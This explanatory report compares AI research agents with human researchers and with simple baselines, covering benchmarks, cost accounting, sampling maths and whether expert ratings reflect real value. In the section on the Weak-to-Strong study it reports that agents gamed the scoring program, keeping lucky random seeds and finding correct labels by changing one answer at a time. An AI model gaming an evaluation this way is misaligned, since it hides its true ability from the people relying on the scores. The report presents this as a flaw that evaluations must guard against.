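RE-Bench gives people and agents the same number of hours. Parikh's reason was that this is simpler than giving them the same amount of money, which would mean deciding how to divide the budget between labour and computing. The best split is probably different for people and agents.

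The two rules can give very different budgets. In a study described below, an agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Eight hours of human work cost $1,200, which would buy 300 agent-hours. But if both use eight GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, the human's eight hours cost $1,328 and the agent costs $20 an hour, so the same money buys only about 66 agent-hours. The agent's cost advantage shrinks as an experiment needs more computing power.

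Calendar time is another option. With enough GPUs, an agent can finish 64 half-hour runs in half an hour, while one person can't do four eight-hour attempts in a day. None of these rules suits every purpose, because someone with a deadline cares about calendar time and someone with a fixed grant cares about money. A study can serve both by reporting scores at several budgets and the cost of each.

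### Where newer models stand

Later models do far better on the RE-Bench tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles pass rates from METR's test logs.

| Model | Share of attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Opus 4.6 is no longer current, so RE-Bench is probably of little use for distinguishing today's best models. METR (2026) reports that most of the tasks it originally used to measure the length of job an AI can handle took people eight hours or less, and that even an expanded set is nearly saturated.

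However, these are pass rates, not normalised scores, and the dataset has no human results. They are strong evidence that agents improved, but they don't update the 32-hour comparison. Newer models also didn't always do better. GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25% of its attempts, a lower share than the older GPT-5.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, whereas a measured ability doesn't become outdated in the same way. That is a good rule for agents' scores, but a comparison with people can become outdated whether the agent or the people did better. People now have better AI assistants too, so beating the experts of 2024 doesn't show that an agent would beat those of 2026.

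### PaperBench's human baseline

PaperBench, the OpenAI benchmark in which agents reimplement published papers, included a small human comparison in early 2025. Through CV screening and a technical test, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and the team assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about.

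Participants worked part-time over four weeks with one GPU. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline is people with AI assistants. Their recorded hours included experiments that ran overnight. After a week, the team graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue.

On the three PaperBench papers where the human attempt lasted 48 hours, the human researchers satisfied 41.4% of the weighted requirements and an agent running on o1 satisfied 26.6%. The agent led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. PaperBench notes that RE-Bench had found the same pattern.

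The comparison probably favors the humans somewhat, because the human figure is the best of three attempts, while the o1 scores are averages over three runs. The best of three is expected to be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, but three attempts are too few to estimate how many percentage points that is here. The agent's extended run also lasted 36 hours instead of 48, but given the plateau, another 12 hours would probably not have closed the gap.

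The agent's setup also made a large difference. Across all 20 papers, o1 scored 13.2% in a simple scaffold and 24.4% in one that changed the prompts and stopped it from finishing early. Starace and colleagues sensibly used the second scaffold for the human comparison. With the simple one, they might have concluded that people were three times as good as o1. The same change reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, so evaluators have to find a good setup for each model before comparing it with people.

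### Comparing agents with published results

Recruiting experts is expensive, so many evaluators use the result reported in a published paper as the human baseline. Two studies from 2026 did this and got almost opposite results.

*ResearchGym* takes five prize-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and removes the authors' method from each one's code. The agent gets the data, the evaluation program and the older methods that the paper used for comparison. To check that each task was solvable, the developers put the authors' method back and reproduced the published scores. An agent running on GPT-5 improved on the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs, by 11.5%, and that run also beat the authors' method.

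ScientistTwo, the research agent from Nam and colleagues, did better than the published result on 86 of 107 problems (80.4%). On those 86 problems, the median improvement was 7.7% and the mean was 25.2%.

| | ResearchGym | ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What the agent starts with | Older methods, without the authors' method | The published method and code |
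| What counts as success | Beating the older methods | Beating the published method |
| Number of tasks | 5 | 107 |
| Budget per attempt | 12–24 hours, $10–20 in model fees | 2–3 days, about $3,765 in all |
| Success rate | 1 of 15 runs | 86 of 107 problems |

ScientistTwo's models are newer than ResearchGym's, which must account for some of the difference. But ResearchGym also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, and both were similarly unreliable. Nobody has published a test of ScientistTwo's models on the ResearchGym tasks.

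The biggest difference between the tasks is probably how much of the answer the agent is given. ScientistTwo has to beat a stronger result, but it starts from that result, so any improvement counts as a success. The human paper also gives it a working idea and often an account of that idea's limitations, and ScientistTwo's first step is to list the limitations. A ResearchGym agent has to come up with an idea of comparable value by itself. Much real research builds on published work, so ScientistTwo's task is realistic, but a win doesn't show that the agent could have written the original paper.

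**Search budget.** ScientistTwo costs roughly 200 to 400 times as much per problem as a ResearchGym agent, although its figure includes virtual machines. It tests two ideas per round for up to four rounds, or eight ideas in total, and may revise each one. If a ResearchGym agent had a 1-in-15 chance of success on each try and the tries were independent, it would have a 42% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Reaching 80% would take 24 tries. A ScientistTwo idea isn't equivalent to a whole ResearchGym run, but the number of attempts could explain much of the gap between their results.

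When an agent tries up to eight ideas, one can win by luck, just as one of ten equally good runs will score highest by chance. ScientistTwo reduces this risk by testing on several datasets and requiring an idea to pass on a small sample first. Luck is unlikely to explain a typical gain of 7.7%, but it could explain some of the smaller ones. Rerunning the 86 winners and the human methods with new seeds would help show which gains are due to luck.

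ResearchGym narrowed 1,387 candidate papers to 90 automatically and then to five by hand, partly to find tasks that needed few resources to run and were easy to score. Nam and colleagues also filtered papers, for instance by whether the published results could be reproduced. Neither set is a random sample of research problems, and both leave out questions that have no numerical score.

Percentage gains are hard to interpret. The same result is a 10% improvement when reported as a drop in error rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, but only a 0.2% improvement when reported as a rise in accuracy from 98.0% to 98.2%. The mean of 25.2% also leaves out the 21 failures. If they count as zero, it falls to 20.3%.

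ResearchGym divides the agent's score by the published score, so an agent can score well without improving on older methods. If an older method scores 78 and the published one 80, an agent that submits the older method unchanged gets 0.975, whereas RE-Bench's formula would give it zero.

The comparison also depends on what counts as success. AutoSOTA, another system that tries to improve on published papers, raised the accuracy of a method for medical time series by 4.45% by enlarging the model and adding a standard training technique. ScientistTwo found a similar improvement that beat the published method on five of six measures, but rejected it because the gain came from general training tricks and not from its new idea. On another paper, where its score covered only speed, AutoSOTA cut running time by 16.7% by removing the calculations that kept the method's answers within the required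 limits.

Nam and colleagues also asked nine experienced reviewers to compare 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers, on a scale where 3 means equal. The average was 3.0. The agent did best on its choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and slightly worse than people on the method (2.9). These scores suggest that the papers are competent. But the agent had human papers to build on, so an equally good paper is not evidence of equal research ability.

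A cleaner experiment would run one agent on the same problems with the same budget, once with the published human method and once without it. The difference in success rate would show how much the method helped.

### The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents and people worked on the same open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than they are.

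The weak teacher, a small language model, labels which of two chatbot replies is better and makes many mistakes. The strong student, a larger model, learns from those labels. The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the same student achieves when it learns from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the mistakes in the teacher's labels did not lower the student's accuracy. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best accuracy were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

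Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperform human researchers. The gap is very large, but the tasks differed, because the people tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. If the two authors who did the tuning worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, one-seventh of the agents' total. The agents also had the humans' code, and according to Anthropic's account, they started from the human result and improved it over five further days. People had given each agent a different research direction, which worked much better than letting the agents choose.

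The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune against the test set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others discovered correct labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score went up. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

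The best evidence that the agents found something real is how their methods performed on other tasks. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and programming, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on that task.

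The team also took a method that had achieved a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Anthropic's production system, using Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's preferences. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences badly, which may be right, but the method hasn't yet been shown to work at that scale.

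The study is good evidence that a group of agents can make rapid progress on a problem with a clear score, but it doesn't show that they would beat people who had 800 hours and the same freedom to invent.

### Agents against 28 safety researchers

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, compared agents with a larger and more independent group of people. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception or flattery in small language models. The human group was 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The team then implemented each idea and scored it in the same way as the agents' methods.

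The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the humans closed 20%.

However, the agents' result for each fault is the best of about 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas. If every idea, human or AI, were equally likely to be the best, the agents would win on a given fault about 97% of the time and on all seven about 82% of the time. Winning on all seven is therefore weak evidence that a typical agent idea is better than a typical human one. The size of the gap on deception is more persuasive.

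The human researchers also never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. Another of their results suggests that the chance to improve matters a great deal. When agents started from the human ideas and refined them, they did about as well as agents that chose their own starting points, so the human ideas were evidently not bad places to start.

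A fairer test would let the researchers see their scores and revise, or would compare their ideas with the agents' first proposals. The current result mainly supports the practical claim that agents can generate and test far more methods than people can for the same money.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

| Item | What to do |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Say how people were chosen and how many dropped out. Report everyone who started, since those who finish may be the strongest. |
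| Expertise | Match people to the exact topic. A PhD in machine learning doesn't make someone an expert in GPU programming. |
| Incentives | Pay for good results as well as for hours. Avoid using the study's own authors as the human baseline. |
| Time | Fix the working hours beforehand, and say whether unattended experiments count. |
| Compute | Give both sides the same hardware. In PaperBench, four human attempts used a faster GPU because the standard one was unavailable. |
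| Tools | Name the AI assistants people could use. Ideally, test people both with and without them. |
| Attempts | Allow the same number on each side, and pick the best in the same way. Limit access to the test score. |
| Contamination | Use unpublished or very recent problems, and check the logs. PaperBench disqualified 10 of 646 agent runs for using forbidden websites. |
| Cost | Add up wages, model fees and GPUs, plus the time people spend checking the output. |

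Few studies can afford all of this. If money is short, publishing the score and cost of every attempt is probably the best place to start, because readers can then compare average results, best results or results at equal budgets.

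## What does a zero-shot baseline show, and which other simple baselines are needed?

A zero-shot baseline shows how much of an agent's score the model could get from a single prompt, without the agent's process. A human baseline can't show this, because an agent may outscore people only because its model is strong. But an agent may also beat the zero-shot baseline for reasons other than its process, such as having more attempts, so an evaluation needs several other simple baselines.

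### How to build one

The evaluator gives one prompt to the agent's own model, in the same version and at the same reasoning setting. The prompt contains the research question, the background material the agent started with, and the required output format. It leaves out papers the agent found itself, because finding them was part of the agent's process. A second version of the prompt that includes them would show how much the literature search contributed.

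The zero-shot model can't run experiments, so it is fairest to ask it for a proposal, with predicted results labelled as predictions. Raters can compare this proposal with the agent's own idea and plan on originality, experimental design and clarity. They can't score whether the evidence supports the conclusion, because the proposal contains no experimental results.

To test the raters, an evaluator can also have the model write a complete paper with made-up results and mix it in with the agent's papers. If raters score its soundness above the minimum, they are giving credit for the appearance of evidence. The evaluator should tell the raters afterwards that the results were made up, and should not distribute the paper further.

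Zero-shot baselines are especially useful when the answer is already public. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a research agent whose tests include FIRE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents must rediscover well-established findings about AI. Many of these findings are probably in the training data of GPT-5, the model used in that test. If a model can state a finding without running an experiment, an agent's rediscovery of it is weak evidence that the agent can discover anything new.

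### PaperClaw's single-model writer

Few evaluations of complete papers include a zero-shot baseline. One exception is *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a research agent called PaperClaw. In its baseline, a single model wrote the code and the paper directly, with no loop of experiments and revisions. An LLM judge, Claude, then scored papers from five systems from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written them.

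| System | Novelty | Soundness | Experimental rigour | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model writer | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| The AI Scientist | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Agent Laboratory | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 4.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| PaperClaw, with human help | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The single-model writer tied with Agent Laboratory overall and scored higher for soundness than three of the four agents. It also scored higher than AutoResearchClaw on experimental rigour. The scores alone don't show whether those agents' experiments had very little value or the judge couldn't tell real experiments from a fluent description of them.

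The comparison can't show how much PaperClaw's process adds, because the papers cover different topics. The agents' papers were also examples from the projects' own GitHub pages, which developers have reason to choose carefully. PaperClaw's score of 7.0 was for papers that people had helped to improve. A fully autonomous paper scored 6.5 (Ye and colleagues call this a tie at 7.0, but their table gives 6.5), and another autonomous draft, which had no measured results, scored 3.0. Those two average about 4.8, the same as The AI Scientist. Two drafts are too few for a reliable average, but they show that PaperClaw's score depends heavily on which papers are counted. Zero-shot papers written by PaperClaw's own model on PaperClaw's topics would be a more informative baseline.

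### The AI co-scientist against single models

Zero-shot comparisons are easier to make for hypotheses than for full papers, because a hypothesis doesn't need results. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0, generates research hypotheses, debates them and revises the best. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, February 2025) compared it with five models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, on 15 biomedical research goals.

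The main measure was an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess in which a hypothesis gains points by winning comparisons against others. The co-scientist overtook all five models as it used more computing time. But the co-scientist's own software judged the comparisons, and it had used the same ratings as feedback to improve its hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the rating may reward things scientists don't value. They also report that newer reasoning models such as o3-mini and R1 were competitive while using far less computing.

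Experts then ranked the outputs of the co-scientist and three of the models, all now old, on 11 of the goals, from 1 (best) to 4. The co-scientist had the best average rank (2.36) and the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). However, random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, and a given system would get 2.36 or better about 40% of the time. The experts' ranking is therefore almost no evidence that the debates and revisions improved the hypotheses. It also doesn't show that they failed to, because a comparison on 11 goals would reveal only a large difference.

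Neither comparison gave the single models as much compute as the agent. *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (2026), on generating hypotheses from databases of linked facts, has a better design. Its agent revises a hypothesis for up to *k* rounds, and the baseline is the best of *k* independent hypotheses from an existing generator. On two biomedical datasets, an ordinary tool-using agent with access to that generator did worse than running the generator repeatedly.

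### Twenty samples for the price of one agent

Suppose one zero-shot sample solves a problem 10% of the time. An agent costs as much as 20 samples and succeeds 60% of the time. Compared with one sample, the agent is six times as good. With 20 samples, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If a perfect verifier can pick out the correct sample, repeated sampling succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 60% for the agent at the same cost. If nobody can tell which sample is correct and one is chosen at random, repeated sampling still succeeds only 10% of the time, far less often than the agent.

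On a task with a verifier, such as making a program faster, the agent therefore has to beat the best of many samples. Research papers have no such verifier, so an agent that usually produces a good paper is much more useful than a set of 20 papers that probably contains a good one.

Real verifiers fall between these extremes. If the verifier accepts every correct sample but also 5% of the wrong ones, and we choose at random among those it accepts, sampling succeeds 66% of the time. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, sampling succeeds 52% of the time, which is less often than the agent. Even a fairly small error rate matters because 18 of the 20 samples are wrong on average.

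The 88% also assumes that every problem is equally hard. If half the problems have a 20% success rate per sample and the other half are impossible for the model, the average is still 10%, but the best of 20 succeeds on only 49% of problems. Evaluators should therefore measure the success rate of repeated sampling on each problem and not calculate it from an average. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one is

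1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With 2 correct programs among 2,000, a budget of 1,000 gives a 75% chance of success.

### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Many zero-shot samples at the same total cost | The agent won because it had more attempts |
| A general-purpose coding agent with the same model | Being able to run code and fix errors is enough |
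| The agent without one component | That component contributes nothing |
| Random search or standard hyperparameter optimisation | Any systematic search of the settings would have worked |
| The unmodified starting code | The score was already there, or the gain is noise |

An agent can be useful without beating all of these baselines. For example, losing to random search would show only that its ideas added nothing on that task.

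### Evolutionary code search against repeated sampling

Evolutionary code search is a good test of equal-cost sampling because it has reliable verifiers. A program such as Google's AlphaEvolve or Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve prompts a language model to modify existing code, scores the results, and uses the better versions as starting points. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. *Random sampling* generates many independent programs with the model and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* generates a batch, puts three working programs from it into the next prompt regardless of their scores, and repeats.

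Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and up to $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Random sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. So letting the model see earlier programs probably helps, but ShinkaEvolve's elaborate selection added little. The team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a few of these results could change.

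The simple methods held up in other settings too:

- On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.
- On ten data-science competitions, with 24 hours each, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, an agent designed for such competitions, on six. Random sampling did so on only two.
- In a search for scaffolds that solve competition mathematics, the automatically discovered scaffolds did worse than asking GPT-4.1-nano each question several times and taking the most common answer.

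The data-science baselines weren't strictly zero-shot. The model's first programs almost never ran, so Gideoni and colleagues added a step to debug them. Majority voting, used in the mathematics comparison, can choose between samples without a verifier, but it only works when answers are short enough to match exactly, so it can't be used to choose among 20 papers.

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with newer models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-terra. They noticed that an agent tends to settle on one approach early and refine it for days. Eight runs on the same task ended with scores from 68 to 100. Their method periodically starts four copies of the agent from the current files, clears the chat history, and continues with the best-scoring copy. On 13 tasks, they compared this method with one long run and with the best of four shorter runs, all at equal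 cost.

| Method | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest mean on 12 of the 13 tasks, so equal-cost sampling isn't always best. Cai and colleagues report a 66% gain over one long run, but like the ratios in RE-Bench, that figure depends on where zero is on the scale. In original units, the mean on one task rose from 72.59 to 72.81, while on another it more than doubled.

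The two studies may have reached different results because their tasks differ in length. A circle packing fits in one short program, so starting again with a fresh sample loses nothing. Runs in *Fork-and-Flush* cost from about $60 to $1,000 and lasted up to several days, so discarding three of four runs throws away a lot of work. Nobody has run both sets of methods on the same tasks, so this explanation is untested.

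### Plain agents and ablations

A more elaborate agent should also beat a plain coding agent running on the same model. ResearchArena's general-purpose agents are useful for this comparison and cost far less per paper than FARS. Another common choice is Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its agent edits a training script, runs it, and keeps the change only if the score improves.

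In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared Autoresearch with five strategies that are more complex, on 18 machine-learning tasks. Every strategy used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run, and the team repeated each run three times. The score was the improvement on held-out data over the unmodified code, as a share of the metric's full range. The search strategy from The AI Scientist-v2 scored 0.193 and Autoresearch 0.192. The other four scored between 0.132 and 0.178.

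This is good evidence that complexity alone doesn't help. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the complex agents, because Zou and colleagues replaced the agents' editors and removed other parts so that only the search strategies differed.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports a better result for a complex system. The system's nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, discuss proposals before using computing time on them. On 24 biomedical tasks, the system reached an average leaderboard percentile of 74.4, compared with 66.1 for Autoresearch with the same model and hardware. When training a small language model, it needed 34 experiments to reach a score that Autoresearch reached after 65.

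However, the nine agents used more language-model tokens. Each training run took five minutes on one H100, or about 17 cents of computing at $2 an hour, so needing 31 fewer runs saves only about $5. The extra discussion could easily cost more than that. The savings would be much larger if each experiment took a day.

**Ablations** can show which parts of an agent matter if the budget stays the same. Gao and colleagues removed four features in turn, including the analysts that propose experiments and the agents' ability to comment on one another's work. The full system did best on all four test tasks, but which removal hurt most depended on the task. They take this to mean that the parts solve different problems. That may be true, but they report only one score per version, and noise alone would also make the worst version differ between tasks.

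Removing a component also measures only what it adds when the others are present. In *Fork-and-Flush*'s ablation on 11 of the tasks, the ordinary agent scored 0.45. It scored 0.55 with only cleared chat histories, 0.57 with only parallel copies, and 0.71 with both. Starting from the version with both, removing the clearing lowers the score by 0.14 and removing the copies lowers it by 0.16. These drops add up to 0.30, which is more than the total improvement of 0.26. Testing each component both alone and in combination avoids counting part of the gain twice.

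### Random search, standard optimisation and the starting code

Much of a machine learning research agent's work is adjusting *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that are fixed before training. Conventional programs have done this for years without a language model. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task, with 24 hours of GPU training and three seeds each. The score, in bits per byte, measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

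| Method | Best score, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Unmodified starting code | about 0.991 |
| Agent limited to 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Random search over the 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent editing the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE, a standard optimiser from 2011 | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
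| Hybrid of a standard optimiser and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

The Opus agent improved on the starting code by 0.014. Random search achieved about a quarter of that improvement, and TPE, which tries settings similar to those that have worked so far, achieved all of it. The improvement alone is therefore not evidence of machine-learning insight. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent still falls short of the best standard methods, but a gap of 0.0002 is far too small to support that with three seeds, so the two are tied. The hybrid's lead is more convincing, and suggests that a language model contributes useful information about training that the optimiser lacks.

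The standard methods had some human help, because people chose the range for each setting. The ranges were wide, and 56% of random search's trials ran out of memory, compared with 11% of TPE's. Narrower ranges would have made random search a stronger baseline. The comparison also covers only one task, and it favours the agent by leaving out the time spent running the language model.

Even the comparison with unmodified code can overstate an agent's improvement. *FML-bench* counts any result worse than the starting code as zero. If an agent's changes had no real effect, its average score would still be positive, because only the chance gains would count. With normally distributed noise, such an agent would appear to improve the code by 0.4 standard deviations. Reporting negative scores as they are avoids this.

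### What to report

A baseline should get as much tuning as the agent it is compared with, but developers usually spend far more time on their own agent. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods, and adjusted ShinkaEvolve because it wasn't competitive at its default settings. They also found that its standard circle-packing prompt contained expert hints. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, and in one of three without them. Giving every method the same hints doesn't make the comparison fair, because both simple methods did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with a plain one. Each method needs its own prompt, developed with the same amount of time and number of trial runs.

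**Total cost.** Besides the costs that a comparison with people has to count, the budget should include planning, discussion, failed runs and the verifier. *PrimeScientist* counts all the tokens its agent spends on planning, which is a good start. Another option is to report the cost of reaching a fixed score, as *AgenticEvolve* (2026) does for a coding agent and OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary program. The agent reached OpenEvolve's final quality for less money in five of six combinations of model and task, once for $0.15 against $3.06. But the OpenEvolve figure covers a complete run, and the program may have reached its final quality long before the end, so the cost of each system should be counted only until it reaches the same score.

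In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), Claude chose which settings an optimiser should search. Five of its attempts beat the default choice on 60%, 64%, 69%, 73% and 76% of 45 datasets. If only one of these were reported, a reader's impression of the method would depend on which one it was. Reporting all of the baseline's runs matters just as much, because an agent can look good beside one unlucky baseline run.

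**Uncertainty over tasks as well as seeds.** Repeating a run with new seeds shows whether the result holds on that task, but only more tasks can show whether it holds elsewhere. The standard error of the average difference between two methods is

√(σ²ₜ ÷ *T* + σ²ₛ ÷ *TS*)

where *T* is the number of tasks, *S* is the number of seeds per task, σₜ is how much the true difference varies between tasks, and σₛ is the noise from a single seed. Suppose both are 0.06. With 18 tasks and three seeds, the standard error is 0.016. Unlimited seeds would reduce it only to 0.014, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 0.012.

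In *FML-bench*, the 95% interval for the difference between the two leaders, based on task-by-task results, is about −0.03 to 0.03. Zou and colleagues also built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and explores more widely when progress stops. It scored 0.208, a lead of 0.015, which could easily be chance if its results vary similarly between tasks. Breaking down an average by type of task can also show where a lead comes from. Nine drug-discovery tasks account for more than four-fifths of AutoScientists' 8.3-point lead over Autoresearch, and the two had the same average on the six protein-engineering tasks.

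## Do good ratings and reproducible results show scientific value?

Good ratings and reproducible results make it more likely that a piece of research has value, but an agent can achieve both and still contribute nothing. Rerunning the code tests only whether it produces the same number, and a rating records what a reader believed after an hour or so with the paper. Researchers usually need new data or other people's work to find out whether the result holds outside the experiment and whether anyone needed it.

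### A wrong result that regenerates perfectly

Suppose an agent trains a program to tell harmless skin spots from cancerous ones and tests it on 1,000 photographs. The dataset has several photographs of each spot, and the agent splits the photographs at random into training and test sets, so 400 of the test photographs show a spot that is also in the training set. The program gets 98% of those right and 75% of the other 600, and the agent's paper reports an accuracy of 84.2%.

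That accuracy figure passes every check on the agent's code, even though the expected accuracy for new patients is 75%. It comes from the right run, a separate script recomputes it exactly, and a rerun with the same seed reproduces it. Reimplementation won't reveal the error either if the paper describes splitting the photographs at random, because anyone who follows the description will repeat the mistake. To find the error, someone has to ask whether the test resembles the intended use, then split the data by patient or collect photographs of new patients.

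Even a correctly measured 75% might be the answer to the wrong question. If the dataset contains only spots that a doctor had already found suspicious, the score is little evidence of how well the model would screen the general public. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI pushes research towards whatever is easy to measure. In its example, an agent searching for solid battery materials can maximise how well a material conducts ions, but the material must also be one that factories can make and that stays stable next to the electrodes. Someone has to decide which of these problems is holding the field back, and so far people have made that decision before the agent starts.

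### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Two linked studies at Stanford tested whether expert ratings reflect more than plausibility by having research ideas scored first as proposals and then as finished projects. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both.

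The AI ideas came from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It looked up related papers and generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, all about new ways of prompting language models. An automatic ranker then picked the best. The study's first author picked a third group by hand from the agent's ideas. Every idea followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in one style. In a small test, experts then did no better than chance at guessing which ideas came from AI.

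Reviewers, who did not know the source, scored each idea from 1 to 10.

| Mean score | Human ideas | AI ideas, picked by the ranker | AI ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The ranker's picks had no significant lead in overall score. The hand-picked ideas had a significant lead in overall score in two of the three tests and fell just short of significance in the test that treated each idea as one observation.

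The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Most of the writers (37 of 49) came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. When the team split each idea's reviewers in half, the two halves agreed 56.1% of the time on whether an idea was among the best or the worst, compared with 50% for guessing.

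The overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers were apparently rewarding ideas that would be interesting if they worked. A reviewer who sees only a few ideas also can't tell how repetitive their source is. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a typical topic were distinct.

For the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each received a random idea from their preferred topics. They could change experimental details but not the method, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

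| Mean score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI ideas lost their advantage. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but none of the differences was significant when each idea was counted once. Some were significant when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but the four or five reviews of each project are not independent. The study therefore does not settle whether the human ideas were better.

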